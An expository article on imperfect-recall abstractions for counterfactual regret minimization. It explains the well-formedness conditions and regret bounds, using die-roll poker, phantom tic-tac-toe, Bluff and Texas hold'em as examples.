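Information that never mattered is the easiest to give up. *Monte Carlo Sampling and Regret Minimization for Equilibrium Computation and Decision-Making* (Lanctot, 2013) imagines two players who toss a coin before a game of Texas hold'em and then ignore the result. Formally, this new game has twice as many information sets, one copy of each for heads and one for tails, so CFR needs twice the memory to solve it. The players can forget the coin toss. Less obviously, they can sometimes forget a die roll that helps decide who wins. Lanctot and colleagues introduced a small game, die-roll poker, to show when this is safe.

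### The game and its smaller version

Each player puts one chip in the pot. Both players secretly roll a six-sided die at the start of each of the two betting rounds. A player can fold, call or raise, with at most two raises per round. A raise is two chips in the first round and four in the second, so nobody can put in more than 1 + 2×2 + 2×4 = 13 chips. If nobody folds, the player with the larger sum of two dice takes the pot, and the players split it if their sums are equal.

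In the full game, a player remembers both of her rolls. In the abstraction, from the second round on, she knows only the sum of her dice and the betting so far, so she can't distinguish a 1 followed by a 5 from a 4 followed by a 2. This is imperfect recall because she could tell the 1 from the 4 in the first round and may have bet differently with them.

The abstraction cuts the number of regret totals that CFR stores by 67%, from 2,610 to 860. The first round needs 90 totals in both versions, so all of the saving comes from the second round, which has 70 combinations of a betting situation and an action. Each combination needs 36 totals in the full game, one for every ordered pair of rolls, but only 11 in the abstraction, one for every sum from 2 to 12.

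### The four conditions

To check whether this forgetting is safe, Lanctot and colleagues compare the abstraction with a perfect-recall refinement, a version of the game in which the merged information sets are split until no player forgets anything. Every game has at least one such refinement, because splitting every set into single histories always produces one. For abstracted die-roll poker, the natural refinement is the full game.

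Suppose both players checked in the first round, and player 1 now starts the second with a sum of 6. Her information set in the abstraction merges five sets of the full game, for the rolls 1,5; 2,4; 3,3; 4,2; and 5,1. The abstraction is *well-formed* if, for any two merged sets, the endings that can follow one can be matched one-to-one with the endings that can follow the other in a way that meets four conditions. For 1,5 and 4,2, the matching pairs each ending after 1,5 with the ending after 4,2 in which the opponent's dice and all the bets are the same.

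| Condition | What must hold for matched endings | Rolls 1,5 and 4,2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs | The payoff at one is k times the payoff at the other | Same sum, same winner, same pot, so k = 1 |
| Chance | The chance probability of one is ℓ times that of the other | Four dice give 1/1,296 for both, so ℓ = 1 |
| Opponent's sequence | The opponent goes through the same information sets and takes the same actions, from the start of the game to the end | He sees his own dice and the betting, never her dice |
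| Own future | From the merged set onwards, the player goes through the same information sets and takes the same actions | She knows only "6" and the betting, and never recovers the first roll |

The constants k and ℓ can't be negative and must be the same for every ending in the matching, but they may differ between pairs of merged sets. So a designer can merge two situations even if every payoff in one is twice the matching payoff in the other. The condition on the player covers only her future, so her past may differ between the two situations, and she forgets that difference.

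The games in which forgetting caused problems fail this test. In the version of Kuhn poker where player 1 forgets her card after passing, folding to a bet loses one chip with the 1 or the 3, so k would have to be 1. But calling loses two chips with the 1 and wins two with the 3. The two-pick game breaks only the payoff condition. Picking L the second time earns −1 or +1 after a first L and always −M after a first R, and no constant k turns −M into +1. The deadlock game breaks only the condition on the opponent's sequence. Koller and Megiddo's hard games break every condition except the one on chance, so an efficient method for well-formed games doesn't contradict their NP-hardness result.

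### Why the regrets cannot cancel

In the two-pick game CFR got stuck because opposite regrets cancelled at the merged set. The four conditions rule this out.

In a single iteration, the counterfactual regret of an action a at one of the full game's information sets J is a sum over the endings z that can follow J:

r(J, a) = Σ_z (probability that chance and the opponent play towards z) × (change in the player's own probability of getting from J to z if she takes a) × (payoff at z)

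Each ending after 1,5 has a match after 4,2. Chance's part of the first factor is ℓ times as large for the ending after 1,5 as for its match, and the opponent's part is the same for both because he makes the same choices at the same information sets. The second factor is the same because the player's own future is the same. The payoff after 1,5 is k times the payoff after 4,2. So the regret after 1,5 is kℓ times the regret after 4,2, for every action and in every iteration.

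In die-roll poker kℓ = 1, so the regrets are equal at the five information sets being merged. The regret at the merged set is their sum, five times the regret at any one of them. Regret matching depends only on the proportions between the actions' regrets, so the factor of five does not change the strategy. Starting from uniform play, CFR therefore produces the same strategies on the abstraction as on the full game, where a player's strategy does not depend on her first roll even though she remembers it.

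The bound follows from applying the inequality of Zinkevich and colleagues to the full game, which has perfect recall. Group the terms of its sum, one for each of the full game's information sets, according to where the abstraction merges those sets. Within a group, the largest regret is at most kℓ times the smallest, and the smallest is at most the average. So the whole group contributes at most kℓ times the regret at the merged set, which regret matching keeps below Δ√(A·T). This gives Theorem 1 of Lanctot and colleagues:

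R_full / T ≤ Δ · K · √A / √T

As before, Δ is the payoff range and A is the largest number of actions. K is the sum, over the information sets of the *abstraction*, of the largest product kℓ among the sets merged into each one.

In die-roll poker, K is the number of abstract information sets. A player has three betting situations per round, and the first round can end in five ways without a fold. That makes 18 sets in the first round and 11 × 15 = 165 in the second, for a total of 183. The full game has 18 + 36 × 15 = 558. CFR's standard bound for the full game uses 558 in place of 183, so forgetting makes the guarantee about three times tighter.

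R_full is the player's regret in the full game, measured against the best strategy for someone who remembers both dice, even though CFR ran only on the abstraction. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees a good strategy for the full game, whereas perfect recall in the abstraction guarantees only that CFR solves the abstraction. The version of Kuhn poker in which player 1 never distinguishes the 1 from the 2 has perfect recall, so CFR solves it. But it isn't well-formed with respect to the full game, so the theorem doesn't cover how well its solution does there.

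The condition on the player's own future is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose die-roll poker had a third round in which players rolled a third die and remembered each of their earlier rolls again. The rolls 1,5 and 4,2 would then lead to different information sets in round three, which violates the condition. But the play that follows them has the same structure and payoffs, and Lanctot and colleagues prove the same bound for such "nearly well-formed" games. They see no practical advantage in relaxing the condition this way.

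### The average strategy needs the memory back

CFR's solution is the average strategy, and Lanctot points out that the guarantee applies to the average computed in the full game. The averaging weights depend on the player's own earlier moves. Suppose that in some iteration she checks with probability 0.9 after rolling a 1 and 0.3 after rolling a 4. That iteration should have weight 0.9 in the average for the rolls 1,5 and 0.3 in the average for 4,2, even though the abstraction gives her the same strategy after both. The exact averages can therefore differ, and storing them takes a table as large as the full game's.

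Lanctot suggests two ways around this. The program can save complete strategies from randomly chosen iterations and mix them when it plays, which multiplies the memory the abstraction needs by the number of saved strategies. Or it can ignore the problem and keep a single average for each merged set. In die-roll poker the single average was exactly as exploitable as the correct ones. Nobody has shown that this holds for well-formed games in general, and Lanctot asks for more experiments and formal analysis.

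### Adding a bonus for even rolls

Lanctot and colleagues then change the payoffs so that the forgotten roll matters a little. If the game reaches a showdown and player 1's second die is even, player 2 pays her a bonus of δ times the pot. The rolls 1,5 and 4,2 both sum to 6, but only 4,2 earns the bonus, so the payoffs at matched endings can differ by δ times the pot.

A *skew well-formed* game meets the other three conditions exactly, and its payoffs only have to be proportional up to a bounded error. Theorem 2 adds a term for this error:

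R_full / T ≤ Δ · K · √A / √T + Σ_I n_I · δ_I

Here n_I is the number of full-game sets merged into I, and δ_I is the largest payoff error among them (times ℓ, if the chance probabilities differ by a factor). Only the first part shrinks as CFR runs longer. The difference between the regrets at two merged sets can now grow by up to δ_I in every iteration. Regret matching controls only the sum of the regrets, and a negative regret at one set can offset a positive regret at another in that sum.

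The extra term is very large, even in a game this small. Lanctot's experiments used bonuses of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8. The largest possible pot is between 18 and 26 chips, depending on the first-round betting, so with the smallest bonus each δ_I is between 0.9 and 1.3 chips. Summing n_I · δ_I over player 1's merged sets gives about 580 chips per game. Nobody can lose more than 14.3 chips in a game, bonus included, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The measured regrets, added up for both players, were below one chip. They grew with δ, as the theorem suggests, and Lanctot and colleagues call the bound very loose.

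The sum is so large because it counts every information set as if play always reached it, and every ending as if it had the largest possible error. Being skew well-formed therefore guarantees little by itself. Even the two-pick game qualifies if the allowed error is large enough. With M = 10 and k = 1, matched payoffs differ by up to 11, so the theorem allows a regret of 2 × 11 = 22, which is twice the whole range of payoffs and well above the regret of 5 at which CFR gets stuck.

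### Letting the chance probabilities differ

Well-formed and skew well-formed games both need chance probabilities that are exactly proportional. If every chance probability in a game differs slightly from every other, a designer may not be able to merge anything. Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, drop this requirement. In their *chance-relaxed skew well-formed* games, the conditions on the opponent's sequence and on the player's own future remain, and three errors measure everything else:

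- The payoff error is the difference between the payoffs at matched endings, after scaling.
- The transition error is the difference between the chance probabilities of getting from the two information sets to matched endings.
- The distribution error compares the histories inside the two sets. It is large if the player should hold different beliefs about where she is in the tree, for example about the opponent's cards.

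Both chance errors are multiplied by the size of the payoffs they affect.

Their proof starts from any given strategy and the amount the player could gain by changing one action at a merged set, whereas the proof of Lanctot and colleagues follows CFR through its iterations. This gain is a weighted average of the gains at the sets that were merged, so at least one of them has a gain no larger than the average. Every other set resembles that one up to the three errors, so the errors limit how much larger its gain can be. Working upwards from the end of the game then bounds the gain from changing the whole strategy.

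The bound holds for any algorithm that produces either an exact equilibrium of the abstraction or a strategy with low regret at every information set. Low regret matters more in practice, because no good algorithm is known for finding equilibria of games with imperfect recall, and CFR can target low regret directly.

For an exact equilibrium of the abstraction, the most that player i can gain in the full game is

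ε = max Σ_levels Σ_I π(I) · [2 × (payoff error + transition error) + distribution error]

The maximum is over the player's plans, a level is one of her successive turns to move, and π(I) is the probability that chance and the opponents bring play to I. For a fixed plan, these probabilities add up to at most 1 at each level, so the total error is at most the number of levels times the largest error at any one information set. The number of levels is the most decisions she can face in one play of the game, and it is often exponentially smaller than the number of information sets.

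In the die-roll game with a bonus of 0.05, Player 1 acts at most twice in the second round, and the payoff error is at most 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 chips. The dice are fair, so there are no chance errors. She can gain at most 2 × 2 × 1.3 = 5.2 chips, compared with a bound of about 580 from Theorem 2. The 5.2-chip bound is still weak, but unlike the 580-chip bound, it is smaller than the most she can lose in a game.

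Weighting the errors by probability also better identifies which situations are alike. In Kroer and Sandholm's example, a poker player holds a pair of aces, kings or twos. Under the largest-error rule of Theorem 2, aces are as far from kings as they are from twos, because in both cases there is some opposing hand against which the winner changes. But few such hands exist for aces and kings, so when the errors are weighted by how likely those hands are, aces are close to kings and far from twos.

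| Class of game | Payoffs at matched endings | Chance probabilities | Error that remains grows with | Guarantee covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-formed | proportional | proportional | no error remains | CFR |
| Skew well-formed | proportional up to δ | proportional | number of information sets | CFR |
| Chance-relaxed skew well-formed | proportional up to an error | may differ | number of decisions in one play | equilibria, and any strategy with low regret at every set |

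### Choosing what to merge

A bound of this kind can also help designers choose the merges that add the least error. But Kroer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether any abstraction meets given limits on size and error is NP-complete, even with one player and a tree of height two. Their proof reduces a problem about grouping points in the plane to this one. Each point becomes an information set with two histories, whose payoffs are the point's coordinates. Merging two sets produces an error equal to the larger of the two coordinate differences, so finding a low-error abstraction is the same as finding tight groups of points.

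Abstraction problems can also be turned into clustering problems. This works when a designer merges sets at only one level of the tree and every possible merge meets the two remaining conditions. The distance between two sets is then the error introduced by merging them. If the payoffs are all on the same scale, this distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour, and fast approximation methods can be used. When the players' own actions determine which set they reach, the aim is to minimise the largest distance within any cluster, and an algorithm from 1985 gets within a factor of two of the best possible. When chance determines it, the aim is to minimise a weighted sum of each set's distance to the farthest member of its cluster. Kroer and Sandholm knew of no earlier work on that version of clustering.

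When payoffs can be rescaled, the error between information sets can violate the triangle inequality. Take three information sets, each with two histories and a single action, whose payoffs are (1, 2), (5, 11), and (10, 23). Multiplying (1, 2) by 5 gives (5, 10), which differs from (5, 11) by 1. Multiplying (5, 11) by 2 gives (10, 22), which differs from (10, 23) by 1. But multiplying (1, 2) by 10 gives (10, 20), which differs from (10, 23) by 3, more than the other two errors combined.

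The factor of two holds for one level at a time. A designer can cluster the sets level by level from the bottom of the tree up, but the merges at each level affect which merges are possible at the others, so the combined result has no such guarantee.

### What the bounds look like in numbers

Kroer and Sandholm computed the best possible clusterings for the last round of die-roll poker, where a player can hold 36 ordered pairs of rolls. With one or two clusters, the bound was larger than the biggest payoff in the game, so it guaranteed nothing. The bound fell sharply at three clusters, and at eight it was below the one chip that a player loses by always folding. It reached zero at eleven clusters, which is the number of possible sums and therefore the number of groups that Lanctot and colleagues had chosen by hand.

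For a test with real chance errors, they made the players' dice correlated, so that similar rolls became more likely than dissimilar ones. The dice had four sides. Suppose player 1 has a sum of 5. If she rolled 1 and then 4, the opponent has probably also rolled low and then high, and if she rolled 4 and then 1, the reverse. No constant ℓ relates the two cases, so remembering only the sum now loses something. The strength of the correlation, c, ranged from 0 to 0.07. (The exact scale is unclear. The paper gives the probability of a pair of rolls as 1/16 minus c times the difference between them, which is negative for some pairs once c reaches 0.03.)

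For each value of c, they computed the second-round abstraction with the smallest bound, ran CFR on it and measured the regret in the full game. With c = 0 the abstraction caused no loss. For most of the larger values, the regret stopped falling after about 1,000 iterations, and the remainder was probably due to the abstraction. At the strongest correlation, the two players' regrets summed to about 0.25, compared with 1 for always folding. The theoretical bounds were up to two orders of magnitude above the regrets at which CFR leveled off, which makes them far more informative than the sum in Theorem 2. However, this is a tiny game with abstraction at a single level, and the errors add up if a designer merges sets at several levels.

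### When the opponent can tell the difference

All of these classes require the opponent's sequence to be the same at matched endings. In *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (2018), Kroer and Sandholm note that the best abstraction methods in practical use don't meet this requirement. Their framework drops it and gives an exact formula for how much a player loses by using a strategy from the abstraction. The formula depends on that strategy and on the best reply to it, so a designer can use it to explain a loss afterwards but not to rule one out in advance.

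The framework covers games with any number of players, zero-sum or not, and abstractions that remove actions as well as those that merge information. It also gives the first bounds for approximate equilibria of an abstraction. Earlier results needed an exact equilibrium or low regret at every information set, but a solver that stops early may produce only strategies from which no player can gain much overall by deviating. If the designer assumes that the merged situations differ in likelihood only because of chance, the formula reduces to bounds that can be used in advance and are at least as tight as the earlier ones.

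Kroer and Sandholm also show that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Their example is the deadlock game with a small ε in place of ξ and without player 1's option to pass at the start. In the full game, she still knows whether the letter is in {a, b} or {d, e} when she picks l or r, and the abstraction merges these two cases.

In an equilibrium of the abstraction, player 2 ends the game after a and e, where that earns him ε, and continues after b and d. Player 1 faces b and d equally often, with opposite payoffs, and cannot tell them apart, so she can only guess and loses ε/2 on average. In the full game, against the same player 2, she would know that {a, b} means b and {d, e} means d. She would pick the winning letter every time and earn (1 − ε)/2. She therefore earns half a chip less in the abstraction, even though the merged sets have zero payoff error.

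Player 1 moves only once in this game, so she forgets nothing, and the abstraction has perfect recall. The loss comes from merging situations that Player 2 can still tell apart. His action in each one reveals the letter to anyone who knows the group. A bound based only on payoffs and chance probabilities does not account for what his actions reveal.

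## Phantom tic-tac-toe and Bluff: regret measured when the conditions fail

The half-chip loss in Kroer and Sandholm's example occurs because the forgetful player's opponent can still tell the merged situations apart. Many natural ways of forgetting have the same flaw, since much of what a player can forget is something her opponent did or saw. To measure the effect in practice, Lanctot and colleagues ran CFR on ten abstractions of this kind in two games, phantom tic-tac-toe and Bluff, which each have about ten billion histories.

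### Tic-tac-toe without seeing the opponent's marks

In phantom tic-tac-toe, neither player sees where the other has moved. On her turn, a player tries to take a square. If her opponent already has it, she finds this out and tries others until she succeeds. He doesn't learn how many attempts she made. The first player to get three in a row wins 1 and the other loses 1.

In the full game, each player remembers all her attempts, failed and successful, in order. Lanctot and colleagues tested four ways of forgetting some of that order. In all four, a player still knows which squares she holds and which attempts failed.

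| What a player forgets | Regret totals CFR stores | Memory saved | Well-formed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 11,695,314 | | yes |
| Order of failures within a turn | 9,347,010 | 20.1% | yes |
| How failures and successes interleave | 1,147,530 | 90.2% | no |
| Order of successes | 1,484,168 | 87.3% | no |
| All order | 47,818 | 99.6% | no |

A player who forgets the order of her successes apparently still remembers the turn of each failure. If she kept only a list of failures and an unordered set of successes, CFR would need fewer than 200,000 totals instead of 1.5 million.

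### Why the opponent's moves stop matching

One of the four conditions for a well-formed game is that the opponent goes through the same information sets and takes the same actions in matched endings. To see which versions meet this condition, number the squares 1 to 9, row by row, and suppose player 1 is on her third turn and holds squares 1 and 9.

- **Order of failures within a turn.** She has just failed at 3 and at 5, in one order or the other. Player 2 doesn't learn about either attempt, so his side of the game is the same in both cases. Every ending that can follow one order has a twin that can follow the other.
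- **How failures and successes interleave.** She has failed once, at 5, but forgets when. If it was on her second turn, then 5 was player 2's first move. If it was on her third turn, he may have taken 5 on either of his two turns. So a history in which he took 3 and then 5 can occur only if she failed on her third turn, and it has no match on the other side.
- **Order of successes.** She forgets whether she took 1 or 9 first. Suppose that player 2 began by trying 1, failed, and took 5. This is possible only if she opened with 1. If she had opened with 9, he would have got square 1, and she couldn't be holding it now.

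A player who forgets all order merges the situations in both of the last two cases, so that version breaks the condition too.

The mismatch matters because CFR weights each history by the probability of the opponent's moves leading to it. In the interleaving case, the weight of an early failure at square 5 depends only on how often player 2 opens there, while the weight of a late failure also depends on how often he takes square 5 on his second move. The balance between the two sides of the merger therefore shifts whenever he changes his strategy, and the regret at the merged set can come to reflect mainly one side.

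### Bluff with a short memory

Bluff, also called liar's dice, is a game of public bids about hidden dice. In the version that Lanctot and colleagues used, two players each privately roll two six-sided dice, then take turns bidding on all four. A bid of "two 5s" claims that at least two dice show a 5, with 6s counting as any face. Each bid must name more dice than the last, or the same number with a higher face. When a player calls the other's bid a bluff, both reveal their dice. The caller wins the round if the bid was false and loses it otherwise. The loser gives up a die, and a player with no dice left loses the game. Lanctot and colleagues solved the rounds with fewer dice first and used the values of those rounds as the payoffs of the opening round.

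Bids can only go up, so each sequence of bids is a subset of the 24 possible bids, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences. Each player can hold any of 21 different pairs of dice, so the full game has about 352 million information sets and 705 million regret totals.

The abstractions follow an idea that Todd Neller and Steven Hnath published in 2011, in which a player remembers only her dice and the last r bids.

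| Bids remembered | Regret totals CFR stores | Memory saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 704,643,030 | |
| 10 | 295,534,218 | 58.06% |
| 8 | 108,323,418 | 84.63% |
| 6 | 22,518,468 | 96.80% |
| 4 | 2,329,068 | 99.67% |
| 3 | 543,900 | 99.92% |
| 2 | 97,608 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 12,600 | 99.998% |

(Lanctot and colleagues print 99.97% for r = 2, but their own counts give 99.99%.)

None of these seven abstractions is well-formed, or even skew well-formed. For example, if r = 2 and the last two bids were her "two 3s" and his "two 5s", he may have opened the round with "one 2" or "one 5". He knows which, and his sequence of actions differs between the two cases, so no matching can satisfy the condition. The forgotten bid is also useful to her, because a player who opens with "one 5" is more likely to hold a 5, which makes his later claim of two 5s easier to believe.

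### What happened to the regret

Lanctot and colleagues ran CFR for both players at once on each abstraction but measured regret in the full game. They compared each player's earnings with those of the best fixed strategy with perfect recall, then added the two players' average regrets. The runs lasted about 10,000 iterations in phantom tic-tac-toe and 10 million in Bluff. The difference is probably due to sampling. Their variant of CFR samples one roll of the dice per iteration, while phantom tic-tac-toe has no chance moves to sample, so each of its iterations covers far more of the tree.

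In phantom tic-tac-toe, forgetting the order of failures within a turn left CFR's regret the same as on the full game, as the theorem for well-formed games leads one to expect. But the theorem only guarantees that the regret eventually goes to zero. After 10,000 iterations, its bounds for the two players still add up to more than 60,000, although neither player's regret can exceed 2 per game when the payoffs are +1 and −1.

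For the other three versions, the regret stopped falling towards zero. Forgetting the order of successes gave slightly better strategies than forgetting the interleaving or all order. The theory doesn't explain this, but Lanctot and colleagues note that it fits the intuition that information about the opponent's moves is worth keeping. A player who remembers when she failed at a square knows by which turn her opponent had taken it. The advantage was small given that this version stores 31 times as many totals as the one that forgets all order.

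In Bluff, regret was higher the fewer bids the players remembered. When they remembered eight bids (r = 8), regret after millions of iterations was only slightly higher than in the full game, and the computation used about 15% of the memory the full game needed. One likely reason is that a player with r = 8 forgets nothing until the ninth bid. More than nine-tenths of the possible bidding sequences are longer than eight bids, so they take up most of the full game's memory, but with only four dice, sensible players probably seldom bid that long.

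### How far the measurements can be trusted

Regret may level off above zero because of the abstraction, since even the best forgetful strategy can lose something to an opponent with a perfect memory. It may also do so because CFR fails to find that strategy, as in the two-pick game. The experiments don't separate the two losses.

The measured regret does give a guarantee for the strategies that CFR actually produced. If the two players' average regrets add up to a small number, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium of the full game, whichever conditions the abstraction breaks. This guarantee requires a separate average for every information set of the full game. However, Lanctot also tried keeping one average per merged set in a small Bluff game, with one die per player and r = 4, and exploitability changed only in the fourth decimal place.

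A designer can guarantee an abstraction's quality only after solving it and computing best responses in the full game, and the result doesn't carry over to other games. In the deadlock game, which breaks the same condition, CFR's regret never goes to zero. In the example by Bošanský and colleagues, the possible loss grows without limit as a single payoff rises, whereas in phantom tic-tac-toe and Bluff nobody can win or lose more than 1.

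### Can the condition on the opponent be relaxed?

The Bluff results led Lanctot and colleagues to suspect that a bound like the one for skew well-formed games might still hold under a looser condition on the opponent. They didn't know how to formulate that condition.

In later work on imperfect-recall abstractions, Kroer and Sandholm partly answer this by allowing one small exception. The opponent's actions may differ between two merged situations if, within each situation, the same action lies on the path to every history. Such an action cannot make one of these histories more likely than another, so it doesn't change what the player should believe. This doesn't seem to help with Bluff, where an opponent bids differently with different dice, so every bid reveals something about the dice.

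The variant of the deadlock game rules out a general bound based only on payoff and chance errors, and Kroer and Sandholm give a second counterexample that is not zero-sum. Chance picks the left or the right half of the game, player 1 chooses l or r, and player 2, who sees everything, decides whether player 1 gets a prize v or nothing. Player 2 earns a small amount ε for awarding the prize when player 1's choice matches the half (l on the left, r on the right) and for withholding it otherwise. Player 1 always gets the prize if she knows which half she is in, but she gets it only half the time, whatever she does, if the abstraction merges the halves. She therefore loses v/2, although the payoffs at matched endings differ by at most ε.

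Any general bound therefore needs a term for how differently the opponent may act in the merged situations. Kroer and Sandholm's exact formula has such a term, but a designer can calculate it only after solving the abstraction. Their simpler bounds leave out the best reply but still depend on the strategies the solver finds. These bounds allow sequences to differ but require that matched endings differ in likelihood only because of chance. In phantom tic-tac-toe and Bluff, the opponent's choices also make their likelihoods differ.

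Carminati and colleagues describe well-formed games as a small class, essentially those where CFR produces the same strategies on the forgetful game as on its perfect-recall refinement. Their method for turning a forgetful game into one with perfect recall also merges decision points on equivalent paths of play, which they identify as the idea behind well-formed games. It works for forgetful games that are not well-formed, but it finds an equilibrium of the forgetful game itself, which doesn't establish how well that equilibrium would do against an opponent with a perfect memory. For forgetting rules like "remember the last eight bids", nobody appears to have published a useful bound that a designer could compute before solving the game.

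## Texas hold'em: strong play from abstractions without a guarantee

Poker programmers used abstractions before such a bound existed. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Three public cards then appear at once (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). Players bet before the flop and after each of these deals, and the player with the best five-card hand from their seven cards wins. The two-player game has about 10¹⁸ states with fixed bet sizes and about 10⁷¹ in the no-limit version, where a player may bet any amount. Bowling and colleagues solved the fixed-limit game in 2015, but the no-limit game is still far too large to store, so programs for it rely on abstractions.

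### Two hands that meet on the river

A typical abstraction regroups the hands in every round. The player knows her current group and all the bets so far, but not her earlier groups. Suppose she holds 7♥ 6♥ and the same five public cards arrive in two different orders:

| | Order A | Order B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flop | K♥ 2♥ 9♣ | K♥ 2♥ J♥ |
| Her hand on the flop | beats 120 of 1,081 possible hands | beats 1,056 of 1,081 |
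| Turn | 4♠ | 4♠ |
| River | J♥ | 9♣ |
| Her hand on the river | beats 965 of 990 possible hands | beats 965 of 990 |

In order A she has almost nothing until the river completes her flush, while in order B she has the flush from the flop on. An abstraction that groups hands by strength puts A and B in very different groups on the flop but in the same group on the river, so she must play them alike there.

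The difference still matters on the river, because only a higher flush beats her. If her opponent only called on the flop and the turn, a higher flush is less likely under order B, where he would usually have raised with it. Under order A, he could have been waiting for the last heart, just as she was. So she can probably bet more boldly under order B, but she no longer knows which order it was.

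The opponent also saw the flop, so his information sets differ between A and B. This violates the condition on the opponent's sequence that well-formed games must meet, which also applies to Kroer and Sandholm's chance-relaxed games. This is not A-loss recall either, because a player with A-loss recall forgets only her own past actions, while here she remembers every bet and forgets cards.

Merging hands on a single board also causes problems. For example, if the public cards are K♦ Q♥ 9♣ 4♠ 2♦, an abstraction might merge 7♠ 7♣ with 6♠ 6♣, which rank next to each other.

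- **Payoffs.** Against 6♥ 6♦ the sevens win the pot and the sixes split it. Against A♦ J♦ both win the same amount. No single constant k relates the payoffs in both cases.
- **Card removal.** A player's own cards cannot be in her opponent's hand. He may hold A♠ 7♠ if she has the sixes, but not if she has the sevens, so the endings in which he holds it have no match.

### What Waugh and colleagues tried in 2009

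Waugh and colleagues compared programs that had different rules for forgetting but used the same amount of computer memory, with about 23 million information sets in each abstraction. The perfect-recall program sorted hands into eight groups in each round and remembered the groups from earlier rounds, so it distinguished 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 cases in the four rounds. A second program forgot its groups after every round. It distinguished all 169 types of starting hand before the flop, and forgetting let it use 64 groups on the flop, 512 on the turn and 4,096 on the river, all describing the current hand.

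The abstractions grouped hands by the average of the squared probability of winning. Squaring favours hands with potential. A hand that is equally likely to end up certain to win or certain to lose scores 0.5, while a hand whose chance of winning stays at 50% scores 0.25.

In limit hold'em forgetting made almost no difference. The two programs tied, within a margin of 2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, and the forgetful one lost slightly less to larger programs. In no-limit the gap was wide. The figures below are winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, with a margin of up to 64:

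| No-limit program | Against perfect recall, 8 groups | Against perfect recall, 12 groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect recall, 8 groups | 0 | −435 |
| 8-group size, forgets only the starting hand | +252 | +68 |
| 8-group size, forgets every round | +327 | +134 |
| Perfect recall, 12 groups | +435 | 0 |
| 12-group size, forgets only the starting hand | +386 | +173 |

The program that forgot every round beat a perfect-recall program about five times its size. Waugh and colleagues suggest that all-in bets explain the difference between the two versions of the game. A player facing an all-in bet mainly needs to know how strong her hand is now, and the programs that forget measure that most precisely.

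In limit hold'em, the gain came from using the memory for information about the public cards. Hand strength alone doesn't show whether a hand is good because of the private cards or because of the public ones, which both players share. Waugh and colleagues sorted flops into 20 types by how each one moved hands between strength groups. A program that remembered the type of flop and a rough measure of past strength beat a perfect-recall program of about the same size by 0.007 small bets per hand.

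That program won the limit equilibrium event at the 2008 AAAI Computer Poker Competition. The 12-group program that forgot its starting hand won the no-limit event. These results came against particular opponents, though, and don't measure exploitability.

Waugh and colleagues acknowledged that their abstract games might have no equilibrium and that CFR had lost its guarantee. Solvers based on linear programming no longer made sense, because they identify a player's whole past by her last action. CFR still ran without changes, provided that players were never absentminded and no two actions at one information set led to the same later set. Hold'em abstractions meet these conditions because the player remembers the betting. Waugh and colleagues also noted that forgetting is "not a strict benefit", since the forgetful 12-group program won less against the weakest program than its perfect-recall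 counterpart (386 versus 435), though that gap is within the margin of error.

### Grouping hands by what they may become

Later designers kept imperfect recall but improved how hands were grouped. The simplest measure, expected hand strength, is the average chance of winning, so it can't distinguish a steady, mediocre pair from a flush draw with the same average. Potential-aware methods instead record how often the next card would move a hand into each of the next round's groups. In 2014 Ganzfried and Sandholm compared these records by earth mover's distance, the least probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another, with each move weighted by how dissimilar the groups are.

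In *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, Fu, Yin and colleagues describe this approach as the state of the art and a component of DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, three programs that beat professional players. In *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, Li and Huang (2026) credit it, together with a 2013 study by Johanson and colleagues, with producing high-quality abstractions for games as large as no-limit hold'em. But the programs' wins are weak evidence about the effects of forgetting information. DeepStack, for instance, re-solves parts of the game during play, so its success doesn't depend on a stored abstract strategy alone.

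### When a finer abstraction plays worse

Refining an abstraction can make its equilibrium more exploitable in the full game, even under perfect recall. In 2009 Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues called such cases abstraction pathologies.

A small game shows how. Chance tosses a coin, and both players see it. Player 1 then attacks or waits while player 2 guards or rests, and neither sees the other's choice. The payoffs to player 1 are:

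| | Player 2 guards | Player 2 rests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, player 1 attacks | −1 | +1 |
| Heads, player 1 waits | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, player 1 attacks | −5 | −5 |
| Tails, player 1 waits | +3 | 0 |

Suppose an abstraction hides the coin from both players. Attacking is too dangerous for player 1, so she always waits. Player 2 always rests, because he would lose 3 by guarding after tails. Player 1 never loses anything by waiting, so her exploitability in the full game is zero.

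If the abstraction is refined so that player 1 sees the coin, she attacks after heads and wins 1, because player 2 still can't see it and keeps resting. Against a real opponent, who does see the coin, the same strategy loses half a point per game on average, because he guards after heads and rests after tails.

Dividing a player's information into finer groups can't make her equilibrium strategy more exploitable if her opponent plays the full game. That strategy is the least exploitable one her groups allow, and finer groups allow every strategy that coarser ones do. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues proved this for perfect recall. Leaving the opponent's information ungrouped is impractical in hold'em because CFR would have to store the opponent's strategy for the full game.

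### How much a river group leaves out

Solving hold'em to test an abstraction takes so much computation that Fu and colleagues looked for a way to judge a grouping method without solving the game. Their *resolution bound* is the coarsest grouping that contains every distinction a method could make under any settings. A method that computes a hand's features only from its present and future chances can't separate two hands for which these are identical, so the bound for such methods merges exactly those hands. Fu and colleagues call this grouping potential-aware outcome isomorphism and prove that it applies to both expected hand strength and the 2014 potential-aware method.

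Leduc hold'em, a tiny game with two jacks, two queens and two kings, shows the effect. Each player gets one card, and after a round of betting one public card appears. A pair with the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card does. A player then has one of nine combinations of private and public card, and four possible cards remain for the opponent. The nine combinations have only three different records:

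| Wins, ties, losses against the four cards | Private card and public card |
| --- | --- |
| 4, 0, 0 | J with J, Q with Q, K with K |
| 2, 1, 1 | Q with K, K with J, K with Q |
| 0, 1, 3 | J with Q, J with K, Q with J |

A player who groups hands this way knows before the public card whether she has a jack or a queen, but if her hand then falls in the bottom row, she forgets which.

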